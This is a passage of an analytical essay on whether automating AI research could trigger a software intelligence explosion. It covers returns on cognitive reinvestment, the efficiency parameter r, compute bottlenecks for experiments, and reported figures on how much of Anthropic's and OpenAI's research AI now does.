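In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the debate as a question about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much better a mind gets by using its thinking to improve itself. He had earlier compared this process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows exponentially if each splitting atom sets off slightly more than one other on average and dies out if it sets off slightly fewer. He asked people on both sides to write down the returns they expected and check them against history, including the growth of the human brain, Moore's law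 and the progress of chess programs. He pointed out that evolution had kept improving our ancestors' brains without any obvious slowdown. But this suggests at most that better brains weren't getting much harder to find, because evolution wasn't using those brains to design the next ones.

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, that most human ability lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and that no single brain has ever designed a mind greater than itself. He also observed that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which uses its discoveries to make more but advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

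The general-purpose models built since then, which undermine Szabo's forecast, also suggest that a mind needn't be as specialised as Chollet thought. His point about civilisation has held up better, since the models learned from what civilisation wrote down. The claim about single brains matters less than it seems, because an AI company can run millions of copies that share a library. His comparison with science remains the most serious objection, and whether it holds depends on how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns.

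### How many doublings for a doubling?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and training methods while the chips stay the same. The crucial quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles.

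Suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the standard model of ideas, technology grows at the rate δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>, and *r* is the ratio λ/β. Research effort *R* now rises in step with software *A*, so the growth rate becomes

$$g=\delta A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Without crowding, λ is 1 and β is 1/*r*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>1−1/*r*</sup>. This factor is 1.12 if *r* is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 0.84 if *r* is 0.8, so it slows down. The table assumes the first doubling takes 100 days.

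| Doubling of software | Days taken if *r* = 0.8 | Days taken if *r* = 1 | Days taken if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 119 | 100 | 89 |
| 3rd | 141 | 100 | 79 |
| 5th | 200 | 100 | 63 |
| 10th | 476 | 100 | 35 |
| All ten together | 2,461 | 1,000 | 628 |

If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 917 days, much as they fit into four years in Chalmers's example. In reality, something would stop them. If *r* were 0.8, progress would gradually slow, but the software would still become about a thousand times as efficient in under seven years. The sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers could therefore matter a lot even without an explosion.

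Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the same ratio in the American economy is only 0.32. For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of research, though the data are limited. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

A high *r* can lead to an explosion only if AI does the research. For chip density, *r* was nearly five, yet Moore's law never led to an explosion, because people did most of the research and their numbers didn't double with every new chip.

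It also needs *r* to stay high for a long time. With no crowding, a tenfold speed-up takes about 20 doublings of software efficiency if *r* is 1.2, which is a millionfold improvement. If *r* is 1.9, it takes seven doublings, or about a 130-fold improvement. For comparison, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. The lower estimate of *r* therefore requires about twice as many doublings as researchers achieved in that time, and all of them must happen before the methods can no longer be improved.

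Some parts of the software clearly can't be improved that much. One example from Cunningham and colleagues is the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. If these use half of the chips' capacity, even perfect ones could only double the speed. Similarly, when two processes each take half the computing, eliminating one gives at most a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is best at improving and then has to wait for progress on the rest.

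### The chips to test an idea

Researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to test changes to learn which ones help. Extra AI researchers may therefore have to wait for chips, as biologists might wait for laboratory space. The calculations with *r* don't include this limit.

To find out how serious the problem is, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If *K* is computing power for research, *H* the number of staff, *w* the wage and *p* the price of computing, then

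$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

Computing got much cheaper compared with researchers. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is high, meaning each can replace the other fairly easily. This version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But an experiment that was large in 2019 is tiny now. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much computing for research while its biggest models also grow 100-fold. It can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size, but no more experiments than before at the scale of its biggest models. When Whitfill and Wu counted these full-size experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,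 which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations imply either that chips are hardly a bottleneck or that chips rule out a software explosion, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This effectively fixes the number of full-size experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research computing going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would barely affect the elasticities, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong.

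Better thinking might ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. If researchers can predict how a change will work in a large model from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. People already make such predictions for some changes, and AI that steadily improved at them would learn more from the same chips. AI that only thought faster would have ideas sooner but still have to wait for chips to test them.

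Large models also take time to train, currently three months or more in some cases. If every generation of AI needed a three-month run, there could be only about four generations a year, even if the research between runs took no time. Companies can shorten training by making it more efficient or by improving an existing model instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help.

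Even with plenty of chips, people might have to keep doing some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which sets the shortage of chips aside, separates two effects of progress. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour for the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, that human share limits how much AI can speed up the work. Halving it would double the maximum speed-up, but running more copies of the AI wouldn't raise that maximum.

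### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that measures how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at AL5.

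This is a very fast rise, but the 26% doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Anthropic also made these measurements itself, using internal records such as Slack messages.

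Other figures have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but writing code is only part of making a finished product. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that people at the company can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

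OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in the same month. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the claim as systems routinely completing research tasks that would take OpenAI's staff days. An intern still needs somebody to choose the project. Routine success on tasks lasting days is also hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate that the company's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, unless the company is counting only well-defined tasks or accepting many failures. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

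AI also shows signs of progress in judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's and human researchers' decisions about how to proceed with a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing a good next step is easier than directing a project for six days, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly.

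Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether all this help is enough to keep the loop going. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, as they assumed, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point over the 16 points, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough". Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

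The conclusion depends on both the staff's estimate and the assumption about *r*. The next table holds the rest of the calculation fixed and shows how high *r* would have to be.

| Productivity with AI, compared with early 2025 | Gain per point | Value of *r* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 |

The top two rows match the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and put the loop far below the threshold for any plausible *r*. In the last row, the loop needs an *r* of 1.8 to sustain itself, just inside the range that Chan and colleagues cite. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself. But the margin is too narrow to be reassuring. The gain per point also seems to be rising, and an average since early 2025 would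 hide a recent jump.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that the quick succession of Anthropic's models in early 2026 might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. METR has since examined Anthropic from the inside. Globaia reports that METR's assessment, dated 5 November, found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so the public largely has to rely on METR's judgment.

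### What the loop produces

If the loop does take off, it will produce AI that is better at whatever the loop rewards, which Cunningham and colleagues warn may be narrow. An AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to keep the loop going, but it doesn't need to understand hospitals or factories. They think rapid gains are more likely in programming, mathematics and other work that a machine can check, and that progress elsewhere may be slow. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI may have to learn from experiments that are slower, noisier and more expensive.

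The loop could therefore start before AI reaches genius level in most fields. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else might be enough to start it, and might then build the broader genius that premise 1 requires. That would make premise 1 easier to satisfy, but not premise 3.

If the loop produced superintelligence in every field, it would still have to test its medicines on patients. In the illustrative drug timetable, thinking already took no time, so any further gain has to come from better thinking, such as finding a quick laboratory test that reliably predicts what a drug will do in a person. A superintelligence might well find ways to avoid the wait that no human genius would, but the change would then be due to superintelligence rather than genius-level AI. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even AI superior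 to people in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Companies could also keep the loop going by spending their growing revenue on more chips. This would ease the shortage of computing for experiments, but it would require building data centres and power stations, which neighbours may oppose. Software research mostly avoids both the construction and the need for local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
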